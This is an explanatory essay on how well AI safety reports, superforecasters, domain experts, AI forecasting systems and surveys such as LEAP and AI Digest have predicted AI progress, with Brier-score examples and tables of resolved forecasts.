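The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) was finished on 5 December 2024 and published at the end of January 2025. In between, OpenAI announced o3, the model that also arrived midway through the 2025 forecasting survey. Bengio added a note saying that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, himself included, had thought out of reach until recently. He asked readers to keep in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the team assessed the risks.

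The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025. According to PR Newswire, it came out on 3 February 2026, about nine weeks after that cutoff, which is fast for a text with over 100 contributors.

The wait between editions causes a bigger delay. Just before the second edition came out, the newest full report relied on 14-month-old evidence. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows four- to elevenfold in 14 months.

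The team issued two interim updates to reduce this delay, but readers still waited more than eight months for the first. The first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) appeared in October 2025 and covered capabilities. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) followed in November and covered safeguards and risk management. It reported that at least 12 AI companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, more than twice as many as at the start of the year.

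The UN panel also plans short briefs between its annual reports, the next of which will inform a meeting in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), which gave advice on the panel's design, had warned that the need for timely output made its mandate different from that of most scientific panels.

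How much the delay matters depends on the question. A year-old report is probably still right about how long it takes to train nurses or pass a safety law, but its account of what AI agents can do is likely to be badly out of date. Panels that rely on published research also have to wait for someone to do the research. By the time solid evidence of a danger exists, it may be too late to prevent the harm, a problem both panels call the "evidence dilemma".

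### What consensus can hide

The UN panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* objects that the panel smoothed its members' differences into a broad consensus, although forty experts from different disciplines and regions were bound to disagree.

A panel that publishes only what nearly all its members accept can hide unlikely but grave outcomes. Suppose that 32 of 40 members put the chance of some catastrophe at 0.5% and the other eight put it at 10%. The panel will call the catastrophe very unlikely or leave it out, but the members' average estimate is 2.4%, almost five times the majority's figure. A planner deciding whether to stockpile protective equipment would want to know that a fifth of the panel put the chance at 10%.

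A consensus report can still include a warning of danger. The UN panel wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but that sentence includes no probability or date.

A survey's median can hide the same kind of risk. The economists' median forecast for participation in 2050, assuming rapid AI progress, was 55%. But when Karger and colleagues combined the economists' individual ranges, the result implied about a one-in-seven chance that participation would fall below 45%. Panels could publish their members' estimates in the same way without requiring them to agree.

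Without probabilities, nobody can check how well an authority forecasts. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the 2026 International AI Safety Report that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. No outcome would prove that statement wrong. Calculating a Brier score requires a probability, and "plausibly" could mean 5% to one reader and 60% to another. If progress does accelerate dramatically, a 5% forecast would score 0.90 and a 60% forecast 0.16, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

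Authorities therefore have little track record on AI, and planners often have to trust them for their achievements in other work. This can mislead planners, as it did when biosecurity experts misjudged AI's progress in their own field. The 2026 edition improves on this because it includes forecasts of AI capabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute.

### Solar power and the difference between a scenario and a forecast

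Official projections with dates and numbers can also mislead. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes an annual *World Energy Outlook*. In the central scenario of the 2010 edition, the agency projected that the world would have about 180 gigawatts of solar power capacity in 2024. The world had that much by early 2015. Through most of the 2010s, the agency started each new edition's projection from a higher level of yearly installations and then projected that they would stay roughly flat, but they kept climbing.

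The agency replied that its scenarios were not forecasts. The central scenario showed what would follow from the policies that governments had adopted or announced, so that governments could see whether they needed to do more. If they then increased their support for solar power, the actual figures would exceed the scenario's.

This defence is fair for a single edition but less convincing for a series of errors in the same direction. The scenarios also depended on the agency's own assumptions about how fast solar panels would get cheaper and how quickly industry could build them, and it could have corrected those assumptions sooner. Many investors and officials used the central scenario as a forecast because the agency gave no probabilities.

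The OECD has published four scenarios of AI progress to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. A ministry might make the same mistake with these by planning for one of the middle ones simply because it looks moderate. Karger and colleagues guarded against this by asking respondents how likely each of their scenarios was, and a planner can ask the OECD's experts the same question.

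## The case for forecasters with proven records

Asking an authority for a probability helps only if somebody later checks the answer. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began checking in the 1980s, after he noticed that respected analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going and what would come next. He collected political and economic predictions from a growing range of experts and waited to see which came true. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports that the experts did barely better than chance. Tetlock published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

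The study gave planners a reason to distrust credentials but identified no one else to consult. A few years later, Tetlock found some candidates in a forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies paid for.

### How the tournament found superforecasters

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for those agencies, ran the tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams forecast hundreds of events of the kind intelligence analysts deal with. *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff* gives the example of whether North Korea would launch a multi-stage missile before 10 May 2014. Teams could use any methods, according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, and the team with the best Brier score won. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* reports that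 thousands of people made over a million forecasts, typically on questions that resolved within a year.

Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers worldwide. The tournament's Brier score ran from 0 to 2 because it added up the squared errors for every possible answer. In an example from *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), a forecaster gives 75% to one of two outcomes, and that outcome happens. The score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125, twice what it would be on the 0-to-1 version. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a forecaster who gave every answer equal odds would have scored 0.53 in the second year, while the best superforecaster, Doug Lorch, scored 0.14. On questions with two answers, a forecaster could score 0.14 by assigning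 about 74% to the right answer every time.

Each year the project named the most accurate 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and put them in elite teams. If they had reached the top by luck, their scores should have fallen back towards the average the following year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) found that they stayed highly accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions on many topics. AI Impacts puts the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next at about 0.65, and reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year, compared with the 2% or so expected from luck alone.

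Some of that persistence came from working in elite teams. Mellers et al. credit mental ability and thinking style, forecasting skills, motivation and a stimulating environment, and conclude that the project partly discovered superforecasters and partly created them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* reports that members of elite teams were more likely than others to share relevant news and question their teammates. A superforecaster hired to work alone may therefore be less accurate than the tournament results suggest.

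### Base rates, updates and smaller questions

Forecasters can learn part of the method. An hour of training improved accuracy by about 10% over the following year, according to Commoncog's *How the superforecasters do it*. The training encouraged people to start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases.

Suppose the question is whether a country's parliament will pass a bill on liability for AI accidents within a year. A forecaster might find that about 10% of comparable bills pass that quickly and start there. The forecaster might then raise the estimate to 15% if the government endorses the bill, and lower it to 12% if a committee delays its hearing. The forecaster can also estimate each stage separately. If the bill has a 50% chance of leaving committee, then a 60% chance of passing the lower house, and then a 50% chance of passing the upper house,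 its overall chance is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15%. If this figure were far from the 10% base rate, one of the assumptions would need another look.

A tournament participant describes a similar check in *Are "superforecasters" a real phenomenon?* After estimating the chance that something would happen within four months, the participant asked how likely it was within one month. If the answer was about the same, the original estimate had ignored the deadline and needed fixing.

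The same participant attributes part of the superforecasters' lead to persistence. Many of the poorer performers stopped forecasting and left their old forecasts unchanged, while the best performers followed the news and sometimes changed a forecast after the event had already happened but before the question closed. The scoring rewarded this because it averaged over time. Suppose two people say 60% on an event that eventually happens, and halfway through one of them moves to 95%. On the 0-to-1 scale, the person who never updated scores 0.16 and the other 0.08, although their first judgements were equally good. Planners also need up-to-date forecasts, but this diligence helps them much less when they have to commit money years ahead.

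### Why consult them about AI

Superforecasters have shown their skill in public, on questions with fixed rules. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) points out that people who make vague predictions can always say the event almost happened or eventually will. A superforecaster who gave a probability and a deadline cannot use either excuse.

Superforecasters also tend to have little at stake in the answer. A retired engineer who forecasts as a hobby doesn't risk a bonus or a research grant by predicting that AI will stall or that it will keep advancing. Their rank depends only on accuracy. They do have some commercial interests, though. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the project, sells forecasts by superforecasters, and its white paper *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021) is subtitled "A Decade of Stochastic Dominance".

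Tournament forecasters also offer breadth. Few specialists know AI, regulation and business adoption equally well, while these forecasters regularly move between elections, bond yields and wars, and sometimes do well on subjects that are new to them. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* notes that practised amateurs on the forecasting platform Metaculus appear to have beaten experts in infectious-disease modelling on several questions about the pandemic.

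### Do they beat subject experts?

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) calls it a common misconception that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information, a claim to which superforecasters owe much of their fame. For this review, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the research consultancy Arb looked for every study comparing forecasters with experts.

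The 30% figure comes from comparing the analysts with the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts. That method drew on thousands of ordinary participants as well as a few dozen superforecasters. It gave more weight to people with better records, then moved the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. The usual reason for the last step is that people who lean the same way often have different evidence, so together they should be more confident than any one of them. The analysts' forecasts came from an internal prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. That market seems to have had few trades. When the project's volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse.

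Good Judgment's *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community* acknowledges that the company has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. The comparison also may not have tested expertise, because analysts may have been forecasting outside their fields. A commenter on the review pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

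Other studies are scarce, and in several of them the experts had aims besides accuracy or were too few to combine into a good group forecast. The best one found that forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one unpublished study compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. Leech and Yagudin are 99% confident that forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models, but they found no good evidence that forecasters beat experts by a large margin.

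A tie would still be useful to a planner, because one panel of forecasters could cover thirty subjects about as well as thirty panels of specialists. The same commenter suggested using forecasting platforms mainly to find the best experts, since a scored record is a more reliable sign of good judgement than a PhD. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment also replied to the review, arguing that combining superforecasters with experts gives the best results.

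Expertise may matter more in forecasting AI than in forecasting most subjects, because people have to understand how models work to predict which abilities will emerge in larger ones. Leech and Yagudin therefore suggested, with only 40% confidence, recruiting machine-learning professionals who enjoy forecasting and keeping the ones who score well.

### The argument over superforecasters and AI

In 2026 Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, went further and argued in a forum post that superforecasters' views on AI should hardly change anybody's mind. He listed four main reasons for deferring to someone: they have a good record on the exact subject, they belong to a profession that selects strongly for being right about it (as mathematics does), they consistently make correct arguments about it, or they are honest and far more intelligent than the listener. He thinks none of these reasons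 applies to superforecasters on AI.

Larsen wrote that superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. The top scorers he recognised in the 2025 survey were specialists in AI risk. However, he admitted that he was more likely to recognise people from his own field and didn't know whether any superforecasters had taken part.

He reported that the superforecasters he had met were smart and reasonable but didn't know much about AI. They relied on considerations such as the low base rate of human extinction from new technology. Larsen thinks this is the wrong base rate, because he considers superintelligence more like the arrival of a smarter species than like another invention. A former Metaculus employee similarly said that professional forecasters often seemed unaware of the arguments that AI might transform or destroy the world, and uninterested in discussing them.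 When someone suggested that the forecasters might simply disagree, the former employee answered that people who disagree can explain what they are rejecting, and these forecasters couldn't.

One writer who replied to Larsen defended superforecasters as a starting point, arguing that forecasts about AI often depend on regulation, adoption and technical progress together, and that nobody, including the people known as AI experts, has a verified record in all three. The writer accepted that the benchmark errors count against superforecasters and that a few AI specialists, Larsen among them, had been more accurate, but argued that being right about benchmarks doesn't show that someone is right about catastrophe. The writer also called Larsen's reasoning somewhat circular, because he was using his own opinions about AI to decide whose to trust.

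Larsen replied that he was judging the arguments for himself, and that this is a legitimate way to decide whom to trust. He is right that people often do this. A patient who knows some biology can tell when a doctor's explanation makes no sense. The patient can also find out whether the doctor's earlier patients recovered, but nobody can look up how often a smarter species has taken over from humans. Superforecasters and Larsen can both reason carefully from their chosen base rates and reach very different probabilities, and no resolved question yet shows which base rate is better.

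Another commenter suggested placing questions on a line from geopolitics to chess. Superforecasters do well at the geopolitical end, but nobody would ask them for the best chess move, and it is unclear where long-term AI forecasts belong. Larsen's objection is strongest for roadmap entries near the chess end, such as the year AI will be able to design a virus. The reply is stronger for an entry such as the first treaty on military AI, which depends mostly on governments.

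### AI systems as forecasters

Since the summer of 2026, planners have also been able to consult AI systems that forecast about as well as top humans on some tests. An AI forecaster is usually a model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides it through a long research process, as Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. A system from Cassi AI breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

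The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, compares AI systems with superforecasters on a test called ForecastBench. A perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always answers 50% scores 50. In October 2026, Harford reported scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. A person could score 68.9 by giving the correct answer a probability of 68.9% every time, so even the top scorers are far from perfect.

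The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Parity came sooner than many expected. In a survey published that February, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many respondents thought such a win would mean little.

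Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the comparison because the human forecasts all date from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, which gave them little chance to use two of their main strengths. The AI systems answer newer questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for the difference in difficulty. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and has an obvious interest in this argument, but the institute itself says its adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned to collect new superforecasts in fall 2026.

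AI systems may also owe much of their accuracy to human forecasts. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and for these, participants can see the crowd's forecast from ten days before their own are due. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that anyone who simply copied the crowd forecast would score 70.93 on those questions. The institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the crowd forecast and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better to copy it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the crowd forecast. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close to demonstrably improving on it. Many challenges on a roadmap have no active market, so an AI forecaster would have to predict them without a crowd forecast.

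Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which its best human forecasters, called Pros, answer the same questions as the AI systems in the same season. The score compares the probabilities the two sides gave to the actual outcomes. In the second quarter of 2025, the ten best AI systems as a team scored −20.03 against the Pros, which means they gave the actual outcomes roughly 18% less probability. By summer 2026 the score was −0.26, or about 0.3% less probability, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten Pros still finished ahead of every AI system. Choosing the systems carefully also mattered, because a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

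Machine forecasters appeal to planners mainly because they can answer so many questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that an AI system can do a week's worth of his research in half an hour, though he works with a company that makes such systems. A ministry could have a machine update every entry on its roadmap each morning and explain any change of more than a few points.

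So many answers also make a record much easier to judge. By August 2026, the superforecasters on ForecastBench had 57 resolved market questions, while some AI systems had up to 3,076. With 54 times as many independent questions of similar difficulty, chance affects the average score only about a seventh as much. A record of that size can show how accurate a forecaster is on each subject. If 5% of 3,000 scored answers concerned AI regulation, a planner would have 150 results on that subject and could compare them with the same system's results on technical progress and adoption. In the argument over Larsen's post, neither side could name anyone with a verified record in all three subjects.

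However, such a record covers only one version of one system, and a company that replaces the underlying model has to build a new one. Alexander reports that AI systems, like human superforecasters, have underestimated AI progress every year. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested the systems about a year earlier, they also did much worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a cyberattack would be if a government passed a particular law. Planners need answers to such questions to choose between preparations, and experts told Alexander that the systems were probably still worse at them than top superforecasters.

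## How each group's AI forecasts turned out

Human forecasters, like the machines, have underestimated AI progress, some groups by much more than others. Comparing groups fairly requires giving them the same questions and waiting to learn the answers. This has happened twice on a large scale, in a 2022 tournament and in a panel that began in 2025. A 2025 survey by the website AI Digest adds results from people who follow AI closely but are mostly early in their careers.

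### A tournament just before ChatGPT

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

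By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The table shows how much probability each group had given to what actually happened on four AI questions. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
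| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but both groups would have misled a planner. For the Olympiad gold, the superforecasters' 2.3% gives a Brier score of 0.95 and the specialists' 8.6% gives 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%.

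These four results are weaker evidence than results on four unrelated questions would be, because they all depended on how fast language models would improve. Anyone who misjudged that was likely to be wrong on all four. There were also few AI specialists among the participants. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the specialists as a small sample, compared with around 80 superforecasters.

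Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Superforecasters and specialists both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored at about the tournament's 3rd percentile.

By contrast, both groups expected more progress in climate technology than occurred. The median specialist expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million.

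In both subjects, the specialists expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Both their knowledge and the optimism that specialists often have about their own field may have contributed to their better AI forecasts.

Neither group's members beat two very simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule, but the median showed no advantage over the trend rule.

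A trend line also did well on a question about forecasting itself. In October 2025, the best AI model in one test had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081, and AI models were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, closing the gap would take about one and a quarter years, so the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that AI would draw level in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. AI had probably drawn level by July 2026, well before the dates by which superforecasters and experts had expected it to overtake the superforecasters. Overtaking is harder than drawing level, so this comparison slightly favours the trend line. Still, a planner can draw such a line before consulting anyone, and then ask advisers why they expect something different.

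### People who follow AI for a living or a hobby

AI Digest found the 421 respondents to its 2025 survey mainly through posts on X and its own newsletter. Epoch AI reports that 73% of them had some professional or academic experience in AI, and that four-fifths of those had five years or less. Three-quarters of the respondents saw more than a 10% chance that machines better than humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Half expected such machines by 2030. The respondents were self-selected and had unusually dramatic expectations, so the accuracy of their forecasts is a useful test of whether such people exaggerate.

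Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true figure. The table's last column shows how many of those ranges did contain it.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
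| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On the five AI tests, an average of 81% of the ranges contained the outcome, almost exactly what good calibration requires. (The OSWorld share may be a little too high, because Epoch AI later raised that result from 66.3%.) This is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than hundreds of separate questions would give, because all the respondents were forecasting the same five outcomes and one surprising result could fall outside most of their ranges.

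The near-perfect median on FrontierMath was partly luck, because two errors nearly cancelled. The median was about 30% too low among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3, and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. Knowing the test well didn't guarantee a good forecast. In May 2025 a writer at Epoch AI, which developed FrontierMath, expected the top score to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast. The writer later attributed the overestimate to reading too much into o3 and into the way the problems were sorted by difficulty.

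The largest error in forecasting AI's abilities was on hacking. Many respondents wrongly guessed that companies would avoid reporting a high score on the hacking test because it would alarm the public and the authorities. Others felt the test was hard and did not extend the trend in its scores.

The revenue forecasts show how extending a trend can fail. The survey gave $4.7 billion as the companies' latest combined revenue, but this included a figure for OpenAI that was months old. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and tripling the correct total would have given $19.2 billion. Their combined revenue in fact grew about 4.8-fold. Someone in OpenAI's accounts department could have corrected the starting figure, but would still have had to foresee faster growth than what most respondents took to be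 the trend.

Their forecast of public concern was too high by a factor of about three. Epoch AI compares this to economists' common complaint that technologists overestimate how much their technology matters to other people. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues more broadly that people known for predicting AI earned their reputations mainly on technical progress, where extending a trend line works well. Nardo thinks that politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine how AI develops, and that the same people have a worse record on those subjects.

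Several well-known people did well in the survey. Cotra came third and the forecaster Peter Wildeford 14th. Among the staff of the AI Futures Project, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. Larsen, the critic who argued that superforecasters' views on AI should hardly change anybody's mind, therefore had at least some forecasting record of his own. But the AI Futures Project names only the employees who agreed to be named. Lifland, who decided how the questions resolved, stayed anonymous.

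Compared with other respondents, the three did best on hacking, where they expected AI to improve faster than the median respondent did, and on public concern, where they expected less worry. Their weakest forecasts predicted too much progress. Vollmer did worst on software repair and the other two on machine-learning research, where all three overestimated progress. Anyone relying on their forecasts would have been well warned about hacking but would have expected automated research somewhat too early.

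### Biology, where specialists were late too

The survey's median respondent also doubted that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but the company later did. Under its rules at the time, the change was justified if a model could either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or give anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, much better help in creating a known one.

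Many respondents argued that models would struggle to invent anything truly new, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But these respondents also wrongly expected that models would not give non-experts meaningful help. Helping a beginner only requires patiently and reliably explaining what experts already know, and GPT-5.2 seems to have done that.

People who knew more biology made the same mistake. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, published in July 2025 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, examined how biology experts and superforecasters judged the danger from language models. Both groups drastically underestimated how much help the models could give, so the capability arrived earlier than they expected.

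For a roadmap, this error is more worrying than a missed test score. If a health ministry believes a danger is five years away when it has already arrived, it will start preparing too late. Biology experts are the natural people to ask how someone might misuse a virus, but they have no special reason to know what next year's language model will be able to explain. The superforecasters in the study did not fill that gap. Answering a question about AI and biology takes both someone who tests new models and someone who knows the laboratory work.

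### A panel of the people whom policymakers would ask

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) comes closest to testing the kinds of adviser a planner might hire. Murphy and colleagues chose people policymakers would be most inclined to consult. The first three surveys, which began in June 2025, included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions.

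Panelists get five or six questions a month, and the organisers plan to continue for at least three years. Panelists answer many of the questions with three numbers. For example, they might give a 25% chance that a score will be below 40%, a 50% chance that it will be below 55%, and a 75% chance that it will be below 70%. They also explain their reasoning in writing. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy, which give them a reason to report what they really think.

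The four kinds of expert gave very similar forecasts. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between pairs of groups and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of them, or 7.8%. At the threshold they used, chance alone would produce about 20. The panel's results don't show economists doubting AI progress or people in the industry exaggerating it, as each group is reputed to do. The groups are small, so the panel could have missed modest differences.

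The experts disagreed widely, but seldom along professional lines. A quarter of them expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in at least half of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040, and another quarter expected a tenth or less. The forecast a planner gets therefore depends much more on the individual adviser than on whether that adviser is an economist or a computer scientist.

Superforecasters agreed with the experts on 69% of the forecasts that measured AI progress. Where the two differed, the superforecasters usually expected less progress. For example, they thought driverless cars would provide 8% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the experts thought 20%. The exception was drug discovery, where the median superforecaster expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45% of the revenue from new drugs in 2040, while the median expert expected 25%.

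### The gap between the panel and the heads of AI companies

The panel's experts expected much slower progress than the people who run AI companies. In January 2025 Amodei predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thought artificial general intelligence would probably arrive during President Trump's second term. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, was more cautious and expected it in five to ten years, possibly nearer five.

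The panel's experts, by contrast, forecast that in 2030 only 23% of their fellow panelists would say that AI progress had been "rapid", meaning among other things that AI could outperform any human software engineer and do years of research in days or weeks. They expected slightly more, 28%, to call it "slow". The median expert thought the number of American white-collar jobs would grow 2% by the end of 2030, while Amodei has warned that AI could push overall unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

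Estimates of danger differ even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the panel's estimate of a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 with Amodei's 25%. The two estimates define the event differently, and neither can be scored yet.

Part of the gap may come from who speaks in public. A chief executive who expects steady, unremarkable progress has little reason to announce it, and investors and journalists pay more attention to bold dates. The panel's members, by contrast, gave their probabilities in private and could win a prize for accuracy. But a chief executive knows what the company is training. The forecasts that have come due since 2025 give some idea of whether the panel's caution was justified.

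### What has happened since the panel made its forecasts

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the top AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, which was almost five years earlier than the median expert expected.

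A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. At the time of the survey, each of the four leading models had solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore added two to the total AI had solved. The experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to about two problems out of 15. On a test this short, a model can more than double the record because it happens to suit a few questions, so the error is less dramatic than the percentages suggest, but the forecast was still much too low.

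In spring 2026, the panel forecast the longest *time horizon* that any AI model would reach by the end of the year on METR's software tasks, at an 80% success rate. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a given success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was one and a half hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster 3.5. Most of that growth had appeared by 8 May, before the survey closed, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

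The same survey asked when AI would manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success. Experts said 2030, superforecasters 2028 and the public 2037. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and public models reach up to 27 hours at 50% success. If the 80% horizon grew at the same pace from Mythos's 3.1 hours, it would have passed 3.5 hours by the end of May and eight hours in October 2026. This is a rough guide, because METR's newer figures use a different success rate and harder tasks, but the experts' date of 2030 already looks several years too late.

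The panel did better on FrontierMath. In mid-2025, when the best score was 19%, the median expert forecast that it would be 31% at the end of the year. It reached 40.7%. The forecast was too low, but the median expert had given a 25% chance of a score above 41.3%. The public's forecast was lower still, at 27%. The experts forecast 55% for the end of 2027 and 75% for 2030.

The FrontierMath result allows a rare comparison between the panel and the AI Digest survey. The survey's mostly junior respondents forecast 40%, about half a year before the panel's highly cited professors and company staff forecast 31%. The organisers also gave the two groups different information. Survey respondents who answered after o3's announcement saw OpenAI's own score for the model, about 24%, whereas the panel saw a best score of 19% from Epoch AI's independent tests. The panel's figure was more trustworthy,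 but it may have led panelists to expect too little.

The panel's most ambitious question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected forecasts from 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025, when only one of the problems had been solved. The median forecast was a 20% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was found with AI in November 2026, about fourteen months after the survey closed.

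The median expert's 20% forecast has a Brier score of 0.64, because the event happened. A quarter of the experts said 10% or less, which scores at least 0.81, and another quarter said 50% or more, which scores at most 0.25. Events with a 20% chance happen one time in five, so this result alone would not prove that the median expert was badly calibrated. It is stronger evidence of that alongside the programming and time-horizon forecasts, which were wrong in the same direction.

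In their written reasons, experts with high forecasts most often cited a claim that Hassabis made in January 2025. He said that Google DeepMind and some mathematicians would solve one of the prize problems, which turned out to be Navier–Stokes, within 12 to 18 months. One expert with a low forecast instead cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to any of the prize problems. Hassabis, an insider with a product to promote, was the better guide here, although the first problem that AI helped to solve was not the one he meant. The president of the institute that awards the prize knew how hard the problems were but badly misjudged how fast AI would improve.

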